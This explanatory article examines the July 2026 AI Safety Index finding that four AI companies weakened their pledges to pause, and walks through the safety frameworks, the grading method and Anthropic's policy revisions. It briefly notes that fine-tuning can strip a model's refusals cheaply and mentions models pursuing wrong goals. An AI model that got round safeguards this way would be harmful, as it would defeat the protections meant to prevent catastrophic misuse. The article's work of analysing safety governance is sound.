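# The July 2026 finding that AI companies weakened their own safety commitments

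## What AI companies promised, and what the study says became of it

On 7 July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published the summer edition of its AI Safety Index, in which outside reviewers grade AI companies on safety. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have "weakened or voided" earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came near stated danger thresholds. Some now cite conditions that depend on what their competitors do. The index's two-page summary adds that the retreat comes "despite calling publicly for a pause".

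Most of these pledges come from safety frameworks, documents in which an AI developer states which model capabilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them.

### How a safety framework works

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "if-then commitments" for these promises. The developer commits in advance to a response if a model reaches a described level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. The response is either stronger safeguards (measures that prevent misuse, theft or loss of control of the model) or a halt until those safeguards exist.

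The steps are easiest to follow in the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic (2023) adopted on 19 September 2023, with biological weapons as the example. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous materials. It placed the models of the time, including its own Claude 2, at ASL-2. One way for a model to reach ASL-3 was to add substantially to the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, beyond what search engines and textbooks already made possible. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that could reliably coach a novice through making a pathogen would clearly qualify. Anthropic judged models by their underlying ability, including anything that further training at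 less than 1% of the original cost could bring out, because a thief could remove a model's trained refusals for about that price.

Anthropic promised to test for these abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts gains from better methods. It would also test every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. The tests were meant to give early warning, so a model that reached the warning level should still need roughly six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Because this margin was larger than the fourfold increase between tests, a model just below the warning level at one test should not have become dangerous by the next. All of this relied on estimates, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a model can do.

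ASL-3 came with two sets of safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would secure its weights (the numbers that make up the model) so that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense. Before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff, world-class experts would have to attack the finished system and fail to get significant help towards causing a catastrophe.

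If a model triggered a test before the security measures were ready, Anthropic had to pause training while staff checked whether it was a false alarm. If it was, Anthropic would write new tests and revise the policy before resuming. Otherwise, training would stay paused until the security measures were in place. If the model had already passed the level, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and its executives would decide whether the danger justified deleting the weights.

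Under Anthropic's pledge, the baseline for measuring danger could change if, say, society's defences against pathogens improved, but not because other companies had released equally dangerous models. That made the pledge a unilateral commitment, one that holds whatever other developers do, rather than a competitor-contingent commitment, which a company may relax if its rivals do not follow similar practices. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In that case, Anthropic could envisage "a substantial loosening of these restrictions", in consultation with governments.

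### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic took the idea largely from METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A week after Anthropic's policy came out, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out what a good policy should include. Such a policy should name the abilities that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections that would contain them and the tests that would catch them in time. It should also commit the developer to pause if protections lag behind, and give outsiders some way to check that the developer keeps its word.

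OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. OpenAI planned to score each model, with and without safeguards, from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, the model's autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would deploy only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. It would continue developing only those that scored high or below with safeguards, except for work to make a critical model safer. OpenAI's internal safety advisers were to treat pausing as a "last resort", though one that might be necessary. The company's leadership would make the final decision, which the board could reverse. In an update for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) restated the limits on deployment and development.

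Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, dated 17 May 2024, was looser from the start. Google DeepMind (2024) called its thresholds critical capability levels and aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute. If a model set off an early warning before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would either "put on hold" further deployment or development, or add protocols, such as a more precise test, to ensure that no model crossed the threshold without safeguards. The company called the framework exploratory and expected it to change substantially.

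Four days later, the UK and Republic of Korea governments published the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which made a practice of three companies nearly an industry norm. Sixteen companies initially signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Meta did not yet have its own framework. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, to publish a framework by the next summit, in France, and to explain how they would act if a model crossed a threshold. In the extreme, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes these thresholds as ad hoc and thinly justified, which makes them hard to compare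 across companies.

The companies did not all start from the same promise. The Index's phrase about pledges to pause "unilaterally" fits Anthropic's original text well, but fits Google DeepMind's less well because its first version already left open an alternative to pausing. Google DeepMind therefore had less of a pledge to weaken.

### Why companies bound themselves, and why the pause cost most

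No law required any of these documents when the first ones appeared. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, took effect only in January 2026. METR argued that voluntary policies could come sooner and would serve as a testbed for later regulation. It also thought that people who disagreed about the danger could agree on conditional commitments, because those who expected catastrophe would get a promise to stop when the evidence arrived, and those who thought the worry was premature would lose nothing until then. METR said explicitly that such policies were no substitute for regulation and that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

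Anthropic also made a commercial argument when it announced the policy. It compared the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product goes on sale. It argued that the threat of a pause would give the company a direct incentive to solve safety problems, because it would have to solve them before scaling further. Anthropic hoped that if other developers adopted the same standard, they would compete to solve those problems, in what it called a "race to the top".

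Pausing was the most expensive commitment because it would delay a developer's next model. Tests, filters and better security also take money and staff time, but a developer can provide them and still release more or less on schedule. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, describes the pledge to "pause the scaling" or delay new models as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. The 2023 policy also promised to manage the company's finances so that it could afford a pause, with business partners keeping access to existing models in the meantime. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) of Google DeepMind acknowledged a milder version of this trade-off in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, warning that stronger safeguards might slow innovation and make capabilities less widely accessible.

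Competition gives companies another reason not to stop. A company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, and the public may gain little if one of them builds the same dangerous model a few months later. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats this as a coordination problem, because one developer's protections are less effective when others do not adopt comparable ones.

In 2023, METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones moved "forward as fast as they can", so it suggested that companies build some flexibility into their frameworks. A developer could keep scaling if it judged the risk from other actors unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways to prevent it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its own scaling was no longer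 safe. The idea of making a safety pledge depend on what competitors do is therefore about as old as the frameworks themselves.

### Wording, compliance and safety

Most people learned of the Index through news reports. The headlines of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* and WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) are accurate, but WBUR's summary says that companies "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". A reader could take that to mean that the companies rewrote a document, ignored a rule still in force, or switched off protections they used to run. Each claim requires different evidence, and the finding about pause pledges is about what the documents promise.

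Changes of wording are the easiest to establish because anyone can compare two versions. *Silent Revision* (2026), which compares successive versions of the frameworks, records that Anthropic's original commitment to pause later became a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Under the later wording, Anthropic could still pause to reduce the risk, but it no longer promised to. The change came in stages. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from March 2025, still opened by describing a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The larger step came with the February 2026 revision, in which Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if safety measures were inadequate, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

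A company can weaken a promise without breaking it. Anthropic's first policy could be amended with the board's approval, after consultation with an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so a revision made that way complied with the policy it replaced. The Seoul text is less clear. It allows signatories' "approaches" to evolve, provided they publish their reasons. The more natural reading is that companies may change how they keep risks below their thresholds but must keep the promise not to build a model they cannot make safe. On that reading, deleting a pause pledge conflicts with a company's Seoul commitment even if the company followed its own amendment procedure. The text can also be read as permission to change anything, including the pause.

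Some companies failed to comply more plainly. All twenty eventual Seoul signatories promised to publish a framework, and Zhang and colleagues report that eight had not done so, which breaks the promise on any reading. It is harder to find out whether a company follows the framework it has published, and at first few people tried. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a May 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that public discussion focused on which companies had a plan and paid almost no attention to what the plans contained or whether anyone was carrying them out. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the press release for the Future of Life Institute's previous edition, came closer to the July finding by faulting companies for doing less than they had promised. The July finding about pauses is that the promises themselves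 have shrunk, which would narrow that gap on paper even if companies behaved no better.

A developer can follow its safety framework exactly and still release a dangerous model, if it set the threshold too high or its tests missed something. METR warned in 2023 that the science of such tests was very new. A developer can also weaken the wording of its framework while its actual protections improve. The Index's reviewers call stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", referring to Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. If they are right, weaker commitments on their own are not very good evidence of worse practice.

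The best-documented case of a threshold affecting what a company did comes from May 2025. Anthropic could not clearly rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the relevant threshold, so, as Zhang and colleagues recount, it launched the model with ASL-3 protections as a precaution. These protections added security for the model's weights and made the model harder to trick into giving dangerous help. But Anthropic already had the safeguards ready, so the launch doesn't show whether the company would have paused without them.

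## How the AI Safety Index was made, what it found and how far it can be trusted

The claim that four companies weakened their pause pledges comes from the AI Safety Index, a kind of report card on AI companies. Staff at the Future of Life Institute compiled a file on each company, and seven outside reviewers read the files and gave letter grades. WBUR's headline called the index a "study", which is a fair description of the evidence-gathering, but the grades are expert opinions. The finding about pause pledges has a somewhat different basis from the grades and is better supported than some of them.

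### How the institute and its reviewers worked

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the European company Mistral, and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It chose them mainly from the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten then, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company was still investing in frontier research.

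For each company, staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, which are specific aspects of a company's conduct, in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (six indicators): which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for, and whether outsiders run tests or check the results.
- Current Harms (nine): how the models score on safety benchmarks, along with the company's record on privacy, serious incidents and military work.
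- Safety Frameworks (four): how well the company's framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk.
- Existential Safety (four): how the company plans to control future systems that match or exceed human abilities, and what research it does or supports towards that.
- Governance and Accountability (four): whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit, and how it treats whistleblowers.
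- Information Sharing (ten): what the company discloses, which voluntary agreements it has joined and what position it takes on safety laws.

Most of the evidence was already public: companies' reports on their own models, research papers, policy documents, interviews, news stories and benchmark results. To fill some of the gaps, the institute emailed the companies a 35-question survey on 20 April, nearly half of it about whistleblowing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

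Evidence-gathering ended on 3 June 2026, and the reviewers received the material the same day. The grading sheets showed the companies side by side, along with summaries of the EU's code of practice for AI developers and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Reviewers could use the laws as background, but the institute did not turn them into a marking scheme.

Four of the seven reviewers work on machine learning at North American universities: Stuart Russell at Berkeley, David Krueger at Montreal, Tegan Maharaj at HEC Montréal and Sharon Li at Wisconsin-Madison. Robert Trager directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Yi Zeng is a professor at Renmin University of China and runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. The Future of Life Institute says all seven volunteered.

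Each reviewer graded only the domains within their expertise, giving each company one letter per domain and adding comments if they wished. The institute described what each letter should mean so that reviewers would judge companies against a fixed standard rather than against each other. It set no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer could base a grade on a single indicator while another weighted them all equally. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. It published the averages and some of the comments but kept individual grades confidential. A published C could therefore mean that two reviewers both gave a C, or that one gave a B and the other a D.

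The summer 2026 edition is the fourth. The first came out in late 2024 and graded six companies. The institute's website gives its date as November, but the press release for the second edition, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), gives December. The July 2025 edition covered seven companies, the December 2025 edition covered eight, and the 2026 edition added Mistral.

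The editions can be compared, but only roughly. The institute carried 35 indicators over from December 2025 and added two, on serious safety incidents and on military use, both in the Current Harms domain. Trager is new to the panel. The July 2025 Index included safety framework grades from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. In 2026 the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence but left the grading to its own panel.

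### The grades

The Future of Life Institute gave no company an overall grade above C+. The table below lists the overall results and the grades for the two domains most directly relevant to pause pledges.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Winter 2025 grade | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
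| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | F |

Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot Grok had mass-produced sexual abuse images of children and that people had used it to "nudify" others, including minors. Serious incidents were one of the new indicators, so part of xAI's fall may come from that addition rather than from worse behaviour since December.

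Six of the nine companies failed Existential Safety, the weakest domain. The reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no explicit strategy for controlling the systems they hope to build. Those three scored higher mainly because they publish relevant research and support outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

In the Safety Frameworks domain, the biggest divide is between the five companies that have published a framework and the four that have not. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have only signed commitments that others drafted, which one reviewer dismissed as generic. Reviewers complained that the published frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds, so outsiders can't tell what test result would trigger stronger safeguards. They also complained that OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal safety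 advisers and that Google DeepMind's framework doesn't make clear which body could stop a release.

Beyond the frameworks, the index found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the institute examined. These trials measure whether people with access to a model get better at causing harm than people without it. Reviewers also flagged the turn towards military work, noting that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped earlier bans on it between 2024 and 2026.

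### Where the scores come from

The published overall scores don't quite match the averages of the published letter grades. The institute uses the American grade-point scale, which runs from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. Anthropic received a C+ for Risk Assessment (2.3), a B- for Current Harms (2.7), a B- for Safety Frameworks (2.7), a D+ for Existential Safety (1.3), a B for Governance and Accountability (3.0) and a B+ for Information Sharing (3.3). These average 2.55, but the company's published score is 2.66.

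The likely explanation is that the institute averaged the exact domain scores and rounded each one down to a letter only for display. If two reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B (3.0) and a third gave it a B- (2.7), the average would be 2.9, which would appear as a B-. Recalculating from that letter would lose 0.2. The institute also published Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 as a C+ (2.3), although it is much closer to a B-. For all nine companies, recalculating from the letters gives a lower score than the published one, by between 0.06 (Google DeepMind) and 0.31 (Z.ai). If the institute had rounded to the nearest letter, some of the recalculated scores would probably have been higher than the published ones.

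Rounding down affected the headlines. The institute announced that three companies had failed, one each from the US, China and Europe, and presented this as evidence that poor safety is a global problem. Rounding to the nearest letter would have given xAI (0.65) and DeepSeek (0.47) a D- and Anthropic a B-, leaving Mistral as the only company to fail. The companies would still be in the same order and none would look good, but the scores are more trustworthy than the letters.

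The same rounding probably explains why OpenAI has two different grades. The results table shows a C, marked as a drop from its C+ in December, but the accompanying text gives it a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, which is 0.02 short of a C+, so the C is correct if the institute rounds down. The drop may be tiny, since a company can lose a letter by slipping from just above a boundary to just below it. Its size is unclear because this edition lists the December grades only as letters.

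The report contains several other errors. It refers to "eight companies" and then names nine. It describes a survey of 35 questions, but the question counts in its table of contents add up to 34, and one of the evidence sheets cites a Question 44. It states that no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety, which is true, but the highest grade there is a D+. On the Future of Life Institute's website, the scorecard leaves out Z.ai, and the grading scale has no pluses or minuses. These mistakes don't change the ranking or affect the finding about pause pledges. They suggest that nobody checked the document very carefully before publication, which is a reason not to give much weight to small differences such as the 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

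### What the finding of retreat rests on

The finding comes from reviewers' comments in the Safety Frameworks domain. The Future of Life Institute did not count how many commitments each company had strengthened or weakened, and no indicator measures how a framework has changed over time. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute also reports one reviewer's view that OpenAI had rolled back commitments, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its pledge to pause and that Meta had backslid on its commitments. The comments are anonymous, so it is unclear whether both views came from the same reviewer.

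The executive summary broadened the finding. There, "reviewers" in the plural argue that the changes undermined safety frameworks across the board, and the phrase applies to all four companies, although the original comment was about Anthropic. In the press, Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, moved further from the original by attaching the same words to a different subject, the companies' public calls for a coordinated pause. The institute writes in its conclusion that the retreat troubled the reviewers more than anything else, so the concern was probably not confined to one or two of them. But the published material doesn't show how many of the seven shared it, or how many graded this domain at all.

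The factual part of the finding doesn't depend on how many reviewers agreed. In its evidence for the Existential Safety domain, the institute describes what each of the four companies used to promise about pausing and what it promises now, with quotations and links to most of the documents. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering, told Krishan that Anthropic and OpenAI had made their pledges depend on what competitors do, while Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped theirs altogether. A reader who distrusts the panel can still check the comparison against the documents. Whether the changes did any harm is a matter of judgment, and the panel's opinion is one among others to consider.

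Some public commentary goes beyond what the texts can support. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Krishan that the companies have "all broken promises now", and Russell said in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The Index gives evidence that companies rewrote their pledges, which leaves room for an unsafe release, but not that they plan to make one.

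The contrast that the Index's two-page summary draws with the companies' own calls for a pause also needs care. OpenAI made its call on 8 June, five days after the Future of Life Institute had closed its evidence and sent it to the reviewers, so the institute probably added the contrast itself, without the panel having weighed it. The calls are also for a different kind of pause. As the institute itself points out, the companies would stop only if several well-resourced developers, in countries including the US and China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. A company can favour that without ever having wanted to stop alone. The calls are therefore consistent with the weaker pledges, though hardly with the stronger pledges that these replaced.

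### Why Anthropic kept its C+

The grades mostly don't reflect the retreat, though one might expect them to if it is as serious as the reviewers think. Of the four companies that the panel faulted, Meta's grade rose, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's stayed the same, and OpenAI's fell, possibly only slightly. Anthropic drew the harshest comment but still has the best grade for its safety framework.

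Part of the reason is how the institute defined the grades. A B for Safety Frameworks means a robust framework that covers the main risks, with defined thresholds, oversight and only minor gaps. A C means a basic one without clear thresholds or detailed governance. These definitions describe the current document, and a company can weaken a promise and still have a more thorough document than its rivals. Reviewers credited Anthropic's framework with the most detailed definitions, thresholds and threat modelling (working out step by step how a model could contribute to a disaster). They also liked that a named executive answers for the policy, and that outsiders will review some of the company's risk reports and whether it follows its procedures. The same edition praised Meta's new framework for describing risks in more detail and criticised Meta for backsliding on pauses.

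The index's weighting explains much of the rest. Safety Frameworks is one of six equally weighted domains, so losing a full point there lowers the overall score by only about 0.17. Anthropic's 2.66 is 0.36 above the cutoff for a C+. To push it below that cutoff through this domain alone, the reviewers would have had to cut its framework score by more than two points, from a B- to roughly a D-. The B- may well already include a penalty for the retreat, but the individual grades that would show this are confidential.

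So Anthropic's unchanged C+ is poor evidence that the retreat was trivial or that the company's safety work held steady. The overall grade was not designed to detect this kind of change. The written comments and quoted texts are more useful for that than the scores.

### Objections to the Index

The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index, is not neutral. As Axios noted, it has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. It says it wants the Index to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Its leaders had also reached their main conclusion well before the July 2026 finding. In the press release for the July 2025 edition, Hardin quoted Tegmark as saying that "self-regulation simply isn't working" and that only binding standards would do.

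One indicator grades companies on whether they endorsed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute lists this statement among its own projects. A company that takes AI risk seriously but opposes a ban would get no credit on this indicator, which is hard to justify in a measure of safety practice. The indicator probably has little effect on the scores, since it is one of ten in one domain.

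Several reviewers share the institute's worries. Axios named Russell, Krueger and Maharaj, and Revanur runs an advocacy group. Krueger called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement published with the results. The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and for having no conflicts of interest, but a reviewer with no financial ties to AI companies can still expect the worst before reading the files. A panel with a different outlook might have given every company higher grades and been more sympathetic to one that didn't want to stop while its rivals carried on.

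This objection weakens the grades more than the finding of retreat. A less worried panel could have judged that the old pledges were unwise or that dropping them hardly mattered, but it would have found the same words missing from the same documents. The panel also gave praise that one wouldn't expect from reviewers who just wanted to punish the industry. It ranked Anthropic first while condemning the company's retreat, and it credited Meta with starting to take extreme risks more seriously.

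Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index's method penalises open-source efforts such as its own. Mistral publishes the weights of its models so that others can run and modify them. It said this lets businesses that use a model build in the safety controls they need. It also said that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else is itself a risk, and that outsiders can examine open models, which makes them a check on that power.

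Mistral has a point about some of the indicators. One measures whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which is very difficult once anyone can download the model and train it on their own computers. But that difficulty is a feature of open-weight models, and it would be strange for a safety index to ignore it. The businesses Mistral has in mind may add good controls, but other people who download the model don't have to.

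The objection also explains only part of Mistral's result. The company failed five of the six domains, and the institute mainly advised it to publish a safety framework and a governance structure, which a company can do whether or not it releases its models' weights. Meta's framework covers both open and closed releases. Mistral also didn't answer the survey, where it could have described any safeguards it doesn't publicise. Krishan observed that the top four companies are American with closed models, while the open-weight developers cluster near the bottom, but Tegmark and Nong warned him against reading too much into this. xAI, an American company with closed models, scored only slightly better than DeepSeek, a Chinese company with open ones. Tegmark would not guess whether the leaders do well because they are American or because they are the richest and have been at it longest.

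Axios' report includes no reply from the other eight companies. The only response in it is from a company that had no published framework to weaken, and that response does not address the finding about pause pledges. The four companies the panel faulted did take part in the survey, and the strongest defence of their changes is in the documents announcing them, particularly Anthropic's.

The Chinese companies could make a complaint similar to Mistral's. Hardin conceded in 2025 that the Index scores companies on self-governance and information-sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI, so voluntary promises are less necessary there. To correct for this, the institute gave reviewers a section on Chinese law and standards in 2026, but it apparently didn't sway them much. They gave Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai a little credit for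 having safety teams, but the institute's recommendations call relying entirely on government guidance "complete passivity".

A more basic problem is that the Index measures disclosure at least as reliably as safety. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they reveal, that it can't independently verify what they say, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. When a company publishes little, reviewers often can't tell whether it has poor safeguards or just doesn't talk about them. In the July 2025 edition, for example, OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind partly by publishing its whistleblower policy and supplying information for the Index, according to Hardin's account.

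The survey may have a similar effect. The five companies that answered it took the top five places, and the four that did not took the bottom four. Answering is an indicator in the Information Sharing domain, so a company gains some credit by taking part. Companies with more to show are also likely to be more willing to answer, and if that explains the ranking, the pattern is only weak evidence of bias. Both explanations probably apply. Tegmark took the participation of more than half the companies as a sign "that they care", and told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. If so, the Index is having the effect the institute wants, though a company could learn to fill in the survey well without becoming safer.

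This method cannot assess some of the most important safeguards. The institute gives the example of spending on cybersecurity to protect model weights, which companies rarely disclose, so an outside grader could miss a large improvement or a serious lapse. Such security was one of the two sets of protections that Anthropic's first policy required for dangerous models. The missing information hardly affects the finding about pledges, which are public, but it seriously weakens any claim about what the companies actually do.

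At least one of the documents the panel graded was out of date. The institute lists xAI's framework as the version of 20 August 2025, although a December 2025 version existed well before the evidence closed in June. Reviewers criticised the August text for having no defined decision-maker and no oversight body, and gave xAI a D for its framework. A D+ for the newer version would have added 0.3 of a point to that grade. Divided by six, that would have raised xAI's overall score from 0.65 to 0.70, which is a D-. One of the Index's three failing grades may therefore depend on which version the reviewers read. The mistake does not affect the finding of retreat, because xAI is not among the four companies it covers. The frameworks the institute used for three of those companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, date from April 2026, and OpenAI's dates from April 2025.

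## What the four companies changed

The Index's phrase "weakened or voided" covers edits by four companies, mostly made in 2025 and 2026. A company weakens a pledge if the new text requires less of it in some situation than the old text did, and voids the pledge if the new text requires nothing. By these definitions, all four companies weakened at least one pledge. "Voided" is harder to justify, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each kept at least one rule that could delay a model.

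The dates in the table come from *Silent Revision*, which collected twelve developers' frameworks up to the summer of 2026 and quotes the old and new wording of each change it discusses. Anthropic's model Claude helped label the changes as stronger or weaker, so the quotations are better evidence than the labels.

| Company | Earlier version | Later versions | New version after 3 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
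| Anthropic | 2.2 (14 May 2025) | 3.0 (24 February 2026), 3.1 (2 April), 3.2 (29 April), 3.3 (26 May) | 3.4 (8 July) |
| OpenAI | Beta (18 December 2023) | 2 (15 April 2025) | None in the collection |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 (4 February 2025) | 3.0 (22 September 2025), 3.1 (17 April 2026) | None in the collection |
| Meta | 1.1 (3 February 2025) | 2 (7 April 2026) | None in the collection |

### Anthropic

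In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its original promise to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk." *Silent Revision* dates the end of the pause commitment to that edit, but version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025, still included a narrower pause.

Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not immediately put in place the ASL-3 safeguards a model needed, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who managed the policy, could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. These could include blocking some of the model's answers or keeping its weights on an isolated network. If no temporary measure was good enough, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It also promised that it "will pause training" of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security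 measures were ready. Once the weights were safe from most thieves, Anthropic could continue training even if its protections against misuse were unfinished.

Version 2.2 also relaxed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic made the change in the same month it launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, and argued that the few employees capable of such a theft made little difference to the risk.

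Under a footnote already in version 2.2, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk, including from its own models, and put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate. The pledge in force before February 2026 was therefore mostly unilateral, with an exception much like the one METR had suggested in 2023.

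In version 3.0, Anthropic removed the training pause and the promises to withdraw a model or delete its weights. For each dangerous capability, it now lists the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do, and separately those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following [the recommendations] unilaterally" because a developer that stopped alone might leave the least careful developers to set the pace.

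What remains of the pause is in an appendix on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which in version 3.0 meant one that could squeeze two years of AI progress into one:

- **Anthropic is well ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to. It will then delay for as long as it needs to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
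- **Competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument for its own. It will then delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is when a pause would set Anthropic back the most. They also don't cover a model that could help someone make biological weapons but could not speed up AI research that much. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and it judges the evidence itself. Under version 2.2, a competitor's recklessness was an exception, set out in a footnote, that Anthropic had to invoke. The change since version 3.0 is bigger than that footnote might suggest, because the promise to delay doesn't begin until Anthropic has good evidence about its competitors.

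Anthropic also turned some required safeguards into recommendations. Under version 2.2, a model that could dramatically speed up AI development needed, at a minimum, security that would protect its weights from states. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt roughly that level of security (SL4 on a scale devised by RAND, a research organisation). Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for threats.

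Anthropic dropped several smaller commitments at the same time. A fourfold increase in effective compute no longer triggers a full round of tests. Anthropic had already dropped the sixfold safety margin in 2024, so nothing remains of the calculation behind its original testing schedule. It no longer promises to tell the US government when a model needs protections above ASL-2, or to rehearse a training pause. It also dropped a watch list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The list's only entry was advanced cyberattacks, which no threshold in version 3.0 covers. This gap is odd because Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic may deal with the risk elsewhere, since it leaves some legal requirements to separate documents.

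In version 3.0, Anthropic also deleted its threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, it had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do this, but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Although the timing looks suspicious, crossing the threshold would not have forced a pause if Anthropic had ASL-3 security in place. Anthropic would also have needed to write a case that it had reduced the risk from a model pursuing the wrong goals to an acceptable level, and it published a report on much the same risk on the day of the announcement.

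Version 3.0 also added obligations. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic must also describe what it has done to press for regulation. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version. Anthropic must also maintain a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls "not hard commitments". These additions would help outsiders see that Anthropic was going ahead with a dangerous model, but would not stop the company from doing so.

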